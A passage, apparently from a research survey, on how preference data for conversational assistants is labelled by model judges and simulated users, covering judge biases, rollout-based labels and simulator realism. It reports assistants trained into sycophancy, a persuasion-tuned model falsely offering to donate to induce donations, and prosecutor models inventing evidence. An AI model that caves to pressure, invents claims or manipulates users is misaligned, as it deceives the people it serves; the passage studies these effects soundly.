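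Letting the judge declare a tie, with no other change, made its verdicts for the two response orders disagree more often in six of Zarei and colleagues' eight settings. With one prompt layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs, yet the disagreement between its verdicts rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

The option to declare a tie worked better when the judges assessed each quality separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries first. Together, the tie option and the analysis reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with separate assessments that had neither. With both changes, the judges declared a tie in both orders in more than half of the comparisons and chose the same summary both times in only 9% to 29%. The ties may be accurate for summaries of similar quality, but they leave few preference pairs.

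Circular preferences, which no set of scores can fit, seem to be a much smaller problem. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries whose comparisons all had a consistent winner, although as few as 117 of the 800 sets qualified in some settings. Judging in both orders therefore removes most of the instability before cycles become an issue. A developer can also rule out cycles by giving each response a single score and ranking by score, though this produces more ties.

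### Length

In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, even though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. This may not be bias, since a longer summary can contain more useful information. After the researchers had the models rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

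*Olmo 3* controls length by filtering the pairs instead. Before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. For chat and multi-turn data, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The model trained on the filtered pairs wrote shorter responses and scored lower on some maths tests, but the developers almost always preferred it in informal trials. At the smaller of two model sizes, it also performed better after later reinforcement learning. By contrast, *CantoneseLLM v2* requires the chosen response to have the longer final answer, which builds a length preference into every pair.

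A length filter can also discard a useful comparison between a short clarifying question and a long answer. Writing both at similar lengths avoids this.

### The judge's own and related text

A judge may favour text from its own model or from related models. This bias is hard to measure accurately because a strong model's responses may deserve to win. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 16 percentage points more support than it gave other models' responses, while the Yi judge gave Yi's responses no extra support. But Qwen's responses were the strongest overall and Yi's were the weakest, so the difference between the judges may partly reflect the quality of the responses.

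The researchers therefore kept the responses the same and changed the judge. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both differences are 7.6 points. Across all four families, the advantage from having a judge of the same family ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. They assigned this text a higher probability, and accounting for that reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This suggests that a judge from another company could still favour text resembling its own, though it does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

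Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to stop a judge from favouring its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. Removing the scoring rubric did not reduce it.

Not all models show the effect. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but found the opposite in Llama 3 8B, and *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern among the frontier models it used to judge child safety.

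A developer can leave out judges related to the models that wrote the responses, or use a panel that represents each model family equally. Awuni and colleagues found that other panel compositions changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Taking both responses from the same model should also help, because a judge's preference for that model's text then applies to both.

### One model in every role

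In a fully synthetic dataset, one model may write the conversation and both responses and then choose between them. TaP comes close to this, since GPT-4 wrote the prompts in one version of the dataset, wrote one of the responses to each prompt, and labeled all the final preference data.

GPT-4o, a related model, then graded the models trained on the data, and Jin, Shen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as a second grader. TaP's data beat two other Chinese datasets in all ten DPO comparisons graded by GPT-4o and in eight of the ten graded by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's grades largely support the result, but DeepSeek-V3 is also a language model and may make the same errors as GPT-4o.

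Training on circular data can still teach an assistant to follow a rule that the developer specifies in advance. Suppose the rule is to ask a clarifying question whenever a request has two likely readings with different answers. The rule then determines which response in each pair is preferred, and the judge only needs to check that one response asks and the other doesn't.

These pairs cannot show that users prefer the question, because no real user in the data wanted to know how long a football game lasts. The judge's preference may only reflect the same training that shaped the responses. A judge from another model family can catch some mistakes, but showing that the rule helps users requires evidence from people.

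Training on the pairs may also teach a model contrasts that nobody specified. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers under pressure. Each model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then received a challenge such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Olmo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

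The researchers found no training examples that openly rewarded giving in. Most of the effect came from pairs in which Qwen3-32B had written the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Although the subject matter of these responses had nothing to do with giving in, training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Reversing their labels reduced the rate to 0.6%.

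Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase. Blank and colleagues suggest that mixing responses from many models dilutes the habits of any one of them. But the more capable models write more of the winning responses and also tend to be more sycophantic, so a judge that rewards quality can still pass sycophancy on to the trained model. Reading the pairs won't reveal this, so a developer has to test the trained model.

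### When to ask, disagree or stop

When correctness can be checked, a developer can often avoid relying on a judge's opinion. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) selected tool-use examples by whether the tools had run, not only by a judge's approval. It reports that verification has to rely on a model for instructions such as a preference that changes midway through a conversation.

There is little direct evidence on how much worse judges are at assessing dialogue behaviour. The 92.7% accuracy on RewardBench and the 57.1% match with people on chat responses come from different judges and scoring rules, so the gap between them does not measure this. *RankJudge* (2026) tests it more directly by having judges compare two conversations, one of which contains a flawed response. The flaws include missed clarifications and unnecessary refusals, which judges are prompted to count as seriously as factual mistakes.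 However, each comparison has a known answer because the flaw was planted, whereas people could reasonably disagree about whether to ask for clarification in many real conversations.

A model judge can recognise the features of a response correctly and still weigh them differently from people. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), every human participant found one reply warmer and the other more direct, and no model disagreed. Yet the people preferred the direct reply by four votes to three, while the models preferred the warm one by fifteen to six. This is a single case, and the warm reply was cut off in the source data.

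Judging the three behaviours requires different information. Disagreement over a fact is the easiest to judge, because the judge can check the fact. Whether to stop depends on whether the user has what they need. A judge instructed to reward completeness may choose a response with more suggestions over a short goodbye, even if the user has just said they are finished. Whether to ask a clarifying question depends on what the user meant, which may not be clear from the conversation.

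For such cases, a developer can replace "Which response is better?" with a narrower question, such as whether "football" has two likely meanings and whether the answer differs between them. A judge can probably assess that, but it can't determine whether this user would have minded being asked which one they meant.

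## Labelling a response by what happens later in the conversation

Annotators who see only the conversation so far can't observe what a clarifying question leads to. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this makes annotators favour answers that assume what the user meant, though they don't measure this tendency. As a remedy, they test continuing the conversation after each response and labelling the response by the result.

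Developers usually simulate the continuation, which lets them return the user to the same state and try the other response. This gives them both *Y(a)* and *Y(b)*, but only for a simulated user. A later section examines how closely simulated users resemble people.

### Double-turn preferences

Zhang and colleagues call their labels double-turn preferences. They started with questions that people had typed into Google and for which annotators had often found several acceptable answers. Each answer stands for a simulated user who had that interpretation in mind. The labelling works as follows:

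1. One model writes six candidate clarifying questions, and another writes a direct answer.
2. A user simulator, which knows the answer each user expects, writes that user's reply to each clarifying question.
3. Another model reads the exchange and gives each user a final answer.
4. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer's score is the share of users it suits as it stands.
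5. The scores determine which response in each pair is preferred. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose four users ask how long a football game lasts. Two mean association football, one means American football and one means Australian rules, where a game has eighty minutes of play.

| What the user means | "Ninety minutes" | "Association or American football?", then an answer |
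|---|---|---|
| Association football | Right | Right |
| Association football | Right | Right |
| American football | Wrong | Right |
| Australian rules | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Share satisfied** | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

The question is preferred because it satisfies three users, while the direct answer satisfies two. If the third user had also meant association football, both responses would have satisfied three users, and the direct answer would have been preferred under the tie-break rule.

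The extra exchange counts against asking a question only when asking and answering directly are otherwise tied. A question that helps one user in a hundred would therefore beat the direct answer, even if it delayed the other ninety-nine without helping them. Simulating one user per answer can also favour asking, because a rare interpretation then counts as much as a common one.

To test the labels, Zhang and colleagues trained models with DPO on the same pairs of clarifying questions, changing only how they decided which question was better. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the final answers match the ones users expected.

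| Base model | Before DPO | Labels from a standard reward model | Double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels gained 4.4 to 5.6 points over labels from a reward model trained on judgements of single responses. The pairs were identical, so the difference must come from the labels. But the comparison is with a general-purpose reward model, not with annotators judging these particular questions.

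All the models in the table always ask a question first. This helps even when a query has only one accepted answer. On those queries, Llama 2 scored 38.3 with double-turn training and 25.4 when it answered directly. One likely reason is that the simulated user already knows the answer and can give hints. For example, it can reveal whether a film came out in the 1980s or the 1990s, which a person asking for the release date wouldn't know. The evaluation rejects replies that contain the expected answer, but not those that narrow it down. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from questions that real users couldn't answer.

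Double-turn preferences raised the F1 scores of models that could either ask or answer from 21.3 to 24.3 for Llama 2, from 28.2 to 29.1 for Llama 3 and from 20.3 to 24.6 for Gemma. These models asked a question in 56% to 61% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues report a 3% improvement over existing methods in judging when clarification is necessary. The results for Llama 2 depend on what counts as a correct decision. One measure is whether the model answered directly when the query was unambiguous and its answer would have been right. The double-turn model scored 61.9% on this, against 57.7% for a separate model trained to predict when to ask and 55.4% for random choice. But on agreement with people's labels of which queries were ambiguous, the double-turn model scored 53.7%, against 59.0% for the separate predictor and 52.1% for random choice.

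These results are compatible because the labels reward asking only when it improves the final answer. If the model can't use the user's reply, asking isn't rewarded, however ambiguous the query is. A question's label therefore depends on the model that answers afterwards. Merging the asking and answering models into one lowered Llama 2's F1 score from 32.8 to 28.7. ACT, described earlier, also judges a model's question by the final answer, but it uses the same model to ask and answer.

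### CollabLLM and the multiturn-aware reward

Double-turn preferences look one exchange ahead and require a known set of short answers. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extend the idea to longer tasks such as writing a document. They score a response *y* in state *s* by the average quality of the conversations that could follow it:

$$\text{MR}(s, y \mid g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid s, y)}\big[R^*(s, y, f \mid g)\big]$$

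Here *g* is the user's goal, *f* is a possible continuation and *R\** is a reward for the whole conversation. MR stands for multiturn-aware reward. The conversation-level reward has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(\text{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

The first part compares the final solution extracted from conversation *t* with a reference solution $y_g$. The second is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. For code and maths, the penalty per token, λ, is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens subtract half a point and the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000. The third is a score from 0 to 1 that a model judge gives for qualities such as interactivity.

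Running every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues simulate at most two further turns and average over three continuations of each response. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its prompt contains the goal and instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort.

To build a dataset, GPT-4o writes several responses to the same conversation state. The response with a higher multiturn-aware reward becomes the chosen response in a DPO pair, and one with a lower reward becomes the rejected response. The conversation then continues with the chosen response and its first simulated exchange, and the process repeats. As in HH-RLHF, later states therefore come mostly from conversations that have gone well. For each of three tasks, 500 conversations produced between 2,303 and 2,627 turns.

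In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately provides code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. A reward for immediate task success gives both responses zero, because the code is wrong and the question hasn't produced any code yet. Two simulated turns later, the question has led to a correct function and receives a much higher reward.

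Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on these rewards, first with the ready-made pairs and then with DPO on responses the model generated during training. They compared it with the untrained model and the same model prompted to ask questions.

| Simulated task | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share of solutions that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
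| Maths: share of correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The average improvement over the prompted model was 18.5%, but the absolute gains were only two percentage points in code and four in maths. Interactivity scores rose by 46.3%, which was to be expected because the training rewarded interactivity directly. A separate test on document writing supports the use of future turns. Rewards based on the next one, two or three turns worked better than immediate rewards, including an immediate reward that combined task success, efficiency and interactivity.

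The model also learned to ask for clarification more often in general. On a set of questions about written passages, it did so in 52.8% of ambiguous cases, up from 16.3% before training. But it answered directly in only 72.3% of unambiguous cases, down from 90.4%, so it asked an unnecessary question in more than a quarter of them.

Wu and colleagues then ran a study with 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Compared with the prompted assistant, it reduced the time by 15.6%. Some participants complained that the prompted assistant repeated its questions, and one CollabLLM user also had to repeat information.

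This evidence is valuable because people, rather than simulated users, judged the result. It shows that the training as a whole helped with one kind of task, but not how much of the benefit came from looking ahead, because no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards. Participants also had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether people would have put up with the questions if they had been free to leave.

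### Comparing branches of the same conversation

Tree search extends several continuations of a conversation and concentrates on the promising ones. JOSH, which Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, introduced, uses this approach for assistants that call software tools. Each task has a list of correct calls, such as booking the restaurant the user wants, so the developer can check success without a judge. The search proceeds in four steps:

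1. The assistant writes alternative responses to a simulated user's message.
2. The simulated user replies on every branch, and the assistant again writes alternatives, until there are eight branches. After that, each branch receives one response per turn.
3. When a branch makes a correct call, JOSH drops the other branches and continues from that one towards the next call.
4. At the end, JOSH returns along the successful path. At each user message, the response on the path becomes a good example and the alternative a bad one, unless the alternative also led to a correct call.

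Lattimer and colleagues train on these examples with KTO, which can use good and bad examples without needing matched pairs of messages. This suits tool use, where one turn may contain a tool call and a message while its alternative contains only a message.

KTO training raised the share of test conversations in which Llama 3 8B made every correct call from 34% to 59%. Training the model only to imitate the successful paths raised the share to 50%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks raised it to 45%. With a different kind of simulated user, the KTO model's gain was smaller, from 26% to 38%.

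JOSH favours whichever branch succeeds first. If one response leads to a booking on the fourth turn and its alternative would have done so on the fifth, the search stops at the fourth and labels the alternative as bad. This encourages efficiency, but it can penalise a question that would have prevented a mistake later in the task.

For tasks without a list of correct calls, *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a repeated search of one conversation tree. The tasks are emotional support and persuading people to donate to charity. In each round, the search chooses a point in the tree by weighing how successful it has been so far against how rarely it has been tried. The assistant adds three possible responses there, and a simulated user replies to each.

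In the support task, a branch succeeds if the simulated user has expressed all their negative thoughts and feelings by the end of the conversation. In the persuasion task, a branch is scored by how much the user decides to donate, up to two dollars. The search passes each result back to every earlier response on the branch, so a response's average result estimates how often it leads to success. Two responses to the same conversation state form a DPO pair if their averages differ.

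Two annotators then compared the responses in 160 pairs from each task. Agreement among the two annotators' labels and the search's label (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.67 for emotional support and 0.59 for persuasion. When an annotator's label differed from the search's, the annotator had often declared a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators couldn't foresee how the conversation would develop, whereas the search's label was based on several continuations. That is plausible, but annotators would also declare a tie if the responses were equally good and the search had separated them by luck. Repeating the search on the disputed pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

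With simulated users, training raised the success rate in emotional support from 64.1% to 80.5% and the average donation from $0.58 to $1.29. There is less evidence from people. Five participants used the support assistants for a week and, over 19 conversations, gave the trained model an average of 7.4 out of 10 for supportiveness, compared with 7.0 for the model without the training.

For a fair comparison, branches must start from the same tool and memory state as well as the same dialogue. If an assistant books the last free table on one branch, the table must still be available on the other. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) therefore saves the state of the tools and memory along with the dialogue, and restores all of it before trying another continuation.

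### When whole conversations compete

Some methods compare complete conversations instead of responses to the same conversation history. In *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025), a model asks questions to find out what a user wants before completing a task. A simulated user is given a persona, a description of the user's background and preferences, which the model can't see. GPT-4, which is also given the persona, writes an ideal response. For each task and persona, the method generates ten conversations and measures how likely the ideal response is after each one. The questions from the conversation that makes it most likely become the chosen sequence, and those from the conversation that makes it least likely become the rejected one.

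TO-GATE first trains the model to imitate the best conversations, then uses DPO on the contrasting ones. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the untrained model's in 83.2% of comparisons, against 73.8% for an earlier method that only imitates good conversations. DPO without the imitation stage reached only 61.3%, which Dou and Liu attribute to noise in the simulated conversations. GPT-4 also wrote the ideal responses, so the absolute figures may be too high.

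Like DiaTool-DPO's pairs, the two conversations share only the opening request, and the label also rewards any useless question in the better one. *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotional support, tries to locate the useful turns by recording how the simulated user's emotions change after every message. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding credit based on the user's next reaction. It also notes that under ordinary outcome-based training, a model learns nothing from a group of conversations with identical results. Branching from one state makes it easier to tell which response mattered but requires more simulated conversations.

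### How many rollouts a label needs

Simulated conversations can end differently even when they start from the same state. Suppose response *a* succeeds in 60% of rollouts and response *b* in 50%. If each response gets one independent rollout, *a* succeeds and *b* fails 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, which ranks them correctly. The reverse happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, and the remaining 50% are ties because both succeed or both fail.

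| Rollouts per response | Right order | Wrong order | Tie | Right among pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 44% | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| 10 | 59% | 25% | 16% | 70% |
| 100 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 93% |

Adding a few rollouts mostly breaks ties, and some of the resulting labels are wrong. Wrong labels are more common with ten rollouts than with one, but the labels are more reliable overall.

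Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, prove a general limit on this error. If the true averages differ by Δ, each rollout's score lies between 0 and 1, and the two responses receive $N_a$ and $N_b$ independent rollouts, then

$$P(\text{wrong order or tie}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2\Delta^2}{1/N_a + 1/N_b}\right)$$

Guaranteeing an error below 5% takes 300 rollouts per response for a difference of 0.1, but only 34 for a difference of 0.3. These figures come from a conservative bound, and a direct calculation for success rates of 60% and 50% gives about 140. Because small differences take many rollouts to detect, a developer may do better to discard close pairs than to label them. Zou and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the simulator's own reward and doesn't show that the reward is valid outside the simulation.

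The rule for ties can turn noise into bias. Suppose *a* is a clarifying question, *b* is a direct answer, and every tie goes to the direct answer, as in double-turn labelling. With one independent rollout each, *a* wins only 30% of the time even though it is the better response, so a rule meant to discourage unnecessary questions also discourages useful ones.

Testing both responses on the same simulated users makes it less likely that they will be ranked in the wrong order. If *a* satisfies everyone whom *b* satisfies, plus another 10% of users, then a test on one user gives the right order 10% of the time, a tie 90% of the time and never the wrong order. Double-turn labelling uses the same users for both responses, so its labels are more reliable than they would be if the two results were independent. But a tie rule still favours the direct answer when there are few users.

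Noise also matters when a developer picks the best and worst of many candidates. If five equally good responses each succeed half the time, one rollout per response will produce at least one success and one failure 94% of the time, and the dataset will gain a preference pair whose two responses are equally good. In CollabLLM's coding data, chosen responses had an average reward of 0.49 (standard deviation 0.62) and rejected ones 0.21 (standard deviation 0.76). This spread includes differences between tasks, so it doesn't measure labelling errors directly, but some errors are likely with three rollouts per response.

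Random errors partly cancel out over a large dataset. If *a* wins 60% of the comparisons that have a winner, the Bradley–Terry model scores it about 0.4 points higher, so training still favours it slightly. But this depends on seeing many similar comparisons, and most conversation states appear only once. More data won't correct a bias that affects every rollout in the same direction.

### How far ahead to look

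One further exchange is enough to show whether asking the football question helped, but other tasks need several. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't consider a second clarifying question, so it can't credit the first for making a second possible. A longer window captures such benefits, but each extra turn takes more computation and gives the simulated user another chance to behave unrealistically. CollabLLM simulates three continuations of up to two turns each, which means as many as six exchanges for every response. Results generally improved as the window grew from one turn to three, but Wu and colleagues chose two as a compromise.

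Looking further ahead can also make a score less accurate. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) uses simulated turns to measure how engaging a conversational assistant is. On one of its test sets, scoring only the third turn gave an F1 of 83.5%, slightly better than the 81.9% from averaging all the turns up to that point. But scoring only the eighth turn gave 57.5%. The framework therefore averages over three or four turns by default.

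A long window doesn't guarantee that a model learns when to stop asking questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), some tasks require two or more questions to identify what the user is referring to, and models trained with two reinforcement-learning methods often asked the wrong number. In one training run, a model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the tasks that needed more. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that had to recover missing details from simulated users. Training raised the share of details they recovered by 38 to 58 percentage points, but models that could choose when to stop asked fewer questions than those with a fixed number and missed some details.

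### What the final reward counts

The reward at the end of a rollout determines which earlier responses training reinforces. A correct tool call is a fairly safe reward because the user wanted the task done. Engagement is less safe because someone who learns that a match lasts ninety minutes may have everything they need and leave. A reward for longer conversations would count that good answer as a failure. CollabLLM reduces this risk by also rewarding task success and penalising length, but its interactivity judge is instructed to give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". A question can therefore earn credit even if it doesn't improve the result, which may be one reason the model asked so many unnecessary ones.

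Persuasion carries a greater risk, because the reward measures what the assistant gets the user to do. In one pair that Wang and colleagues publish, a simulated user thanks the assistant for information about a charity. The rejected response is "You're welcome!" and the chosen one is "I think I will donate $2. Would you be willing to do the same?" The assistant had learned from conversations between people, who could make such an offer sincerely, but a language model has no money to donate. The search rewarded the false statement because it led to donations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse such systems for manipulation and call for transparency, consent and regulation.

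*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when training rewards only persuasion. Models played prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court and tried to convince a simulated juror to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could check for invented claims. The training used reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs, but pairs ranked by the same reward would favour the same behaviour.

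When the juror was sceptical, training a four-billion-parameter model raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Models also invented more claims when they later played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had never trained in. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones.

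Telling the models which strategies were unacceptable, or first training them on honest examples, helped at first, but much of the benefit faded as training continued. Teaching a model to recognise invented claims hardly changed how often it used unacceptable strategies. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable strategy worked better, cutting their number by more than half in models that had received instructions but no honest examples. However, those models were also less persuasive than the ones trained without a penalty. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining the instructions, examples from a stronger model and the penalty, though false and misleading claims remained harder to remove than coercive tactics.

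## How well simulated users stand in for real ones

If a simulated user behaves unlike a real one, extra rollouts only give the developer more confidence in a wrong label.

Most developers build a user simulator by instructing an ordinary assistant model to play a user with a certain goal. Others fine-tune a model on real users' messages so that it learns to produce the user's half of a conversation.

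### Why a model playing a user is too easy to please

Assistant models are trained to be clear, complete and helpful, and telling them to play a user doesn't undo that training. They tend to write tidy messages, answer whatever the assistant asks and keep to their goal. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants make worse simulators. They instead trained models called UserLMs on users' messages. When UserLMs played the user in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. A lower score doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic, since incoherent user messages would lower it too.

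Comparisons with real conversations are better evidence. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had simulators attempt the same tasks as the users in about 1,000 real chats. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini playing "a human user" wrote 418 and GPT-5.2 wrote 659. The prompted models also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves. A persona suited to the task raised GPT-5.2's average to 2,102 words, making its length even less realistic.

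A UserLM came closer to real users on most measures, but it was trained on WildChat, which supplied some of the test conversations. Its messages averaged 90 words, although its recommended settings reject any message longer than 25.

A simulated user that is too cooperative can reverse a preference label. Suppose "ninety minutes" satisfies 70% of the people who ask how long a football game lasts. If the assistant instead asks which sport they mean, 95% of those who reply end up satisfied, and those who don't reply get no answer. With a simulator that always replies, the clarifying question succeeds 95% of the time, so it becomes the chosen response. If only 65% of real users would reply, asking would satisfy 62% of all users, and the direct answer should have been chosen.

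A simulated user can also be too predictable. If it reacts in almost the same way every time, three continuations of a response contain little more information than one.

### Training one assistant against different simulators

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh and colleagues judge a simulator by the assistant it helps to train. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different simulators and kept the judges, scoring instructions and training method the same. The four main simulators all came from one 14-billion-parameter model:

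- **Role-play** used CollabLLM's instructions for playing a user and wrote every message, including the first.
- **Role-play with real openings** started from a real user's first message in WildChat and wrote the rest.
- **Role-play with real openings and personas** also received a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
- **The fine-tuned simulator** started from the same real openings, but had trained on about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It had learned to predict the user's next message, or that the user would leave, from the user's goal and the conversation so far.

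Each simulated conversation lasted up to five exchanges. Two judge models, which were given the user's goal, then scored it from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to earn higher scores. This method doesn't use preference pairs, but it depends on the simulator in the same way, because the simulator generates what follows each response.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic and saw responses from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. They picked the better response each time, and the conversation continued from it.

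| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against role-play vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator vs. trained against role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the fine-tuned simulator produced a measurable improvement for people, but training against role-play did not. Because both assistants responded to the same history at every turn, the study compares their responses rather than the documents each would have produced alone. It also tested only the simplest role-play, which differs from the fine-tuned simulator in both its invented openings and its later messages.

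A second test, WildBench, included all four simulators. It contains 1,024 real conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. The assistant writes only the final response in each, and three models that had not judged responses in training check it against that conversation's list of requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Win rate of the fine-tuned simulator's assistant against this one |
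|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – | 68.4% |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| Role-play, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | – |

Starting simulated conversations from real messages added 3.0 points to the share of requirements met, and fine-tuning the simulator added 3.8 points to the best role-play result. Varying the personas added only 1.1 points. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them in 51.0% of comparisons, which is within the margin of error. A developer who can't fine-tune a simulator could still get more than half of the total gain by using real opening messages and varied personas.

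The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks. In creative writing, the share of requirements met was 12.9 percentage points higher for the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator than for the one trained against simple role-play. In maths and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mainly on solving the problem rather than adapting to the user.

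Using a larger model did not make role-play more useful. When newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters role-played users with personas, the resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, not significantly different from the original 57.7%. With fine-tuned simulators, increasing the size from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of requirements met from 61.5% to 64.8%. A likely explanation is that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a user, while a larger fine-tuned model can learn more of the variety in real messages.

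The researchers also trained an assistant without any simulator. They cut real conversations off at each user message, had the assistant respond and scored only that response. This assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, more than all three role-play assistants and about as many as the one trained against the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours this method because it also tests one response to a recorded conversation, so it can't give credit for a question that only helps later in the conversation. Still, for this kind of task, scoring single responses to real conversations worked better than simulating later turns with a role-playing user.

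### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

An assistant can learn to please one particular simulator. To detect this, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained against. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives judge scores out of 100.

| Assistant trained against | Tested with role-play | Tested with the fine-tuned simulator | Tested with the second fine-tuned simulator |
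|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Scores in different columns aren't comparable, because some simulated users are harder to satisfy than others. Within the role-play column, the three trained assistants score almost the same. With the second fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained against simple role-play scores almost ten points below the best one. A developer who tested that assistant only with the simulator it was trained against would see a gain of 20 points, although people found it no better than the untrained assistant. Testing with a simulator not used in training is much cheaper than a user study and would have revealed the problem early in this case.

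CollabLLM, however, also trained with a role-playing simulator, and people were more satisfied with it than with the model it started from, so role-play training can work. CollabLLM used a larger model, trained it specifically on document writing, and rewarded similarity to a finished document, whereas Suh and colleagues trained on general chat with a general score for helpfulness. Any of these could explain the different results, and nobody has yet tested them separately.

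The experiment doesn't show whether the choice of simulator matters as much for stronger assistants, because its assistants had only 3 billion parameters. A repeat with 1.5-billion-parameter assistants produced the same ranking of simulators on WildBench. Each assistant was trained once with each simulator, so the confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

### When real people replace the simulated customer

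Simulated users can also misrepresent how often an assistant succeeds. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order, and a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, grouped the tasks by how many attempts succeeded, and chose three from each of the six groups. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer, with each person doing four tasks.

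Because of this selection, the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points within each difficulty level. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three attempts out of five.

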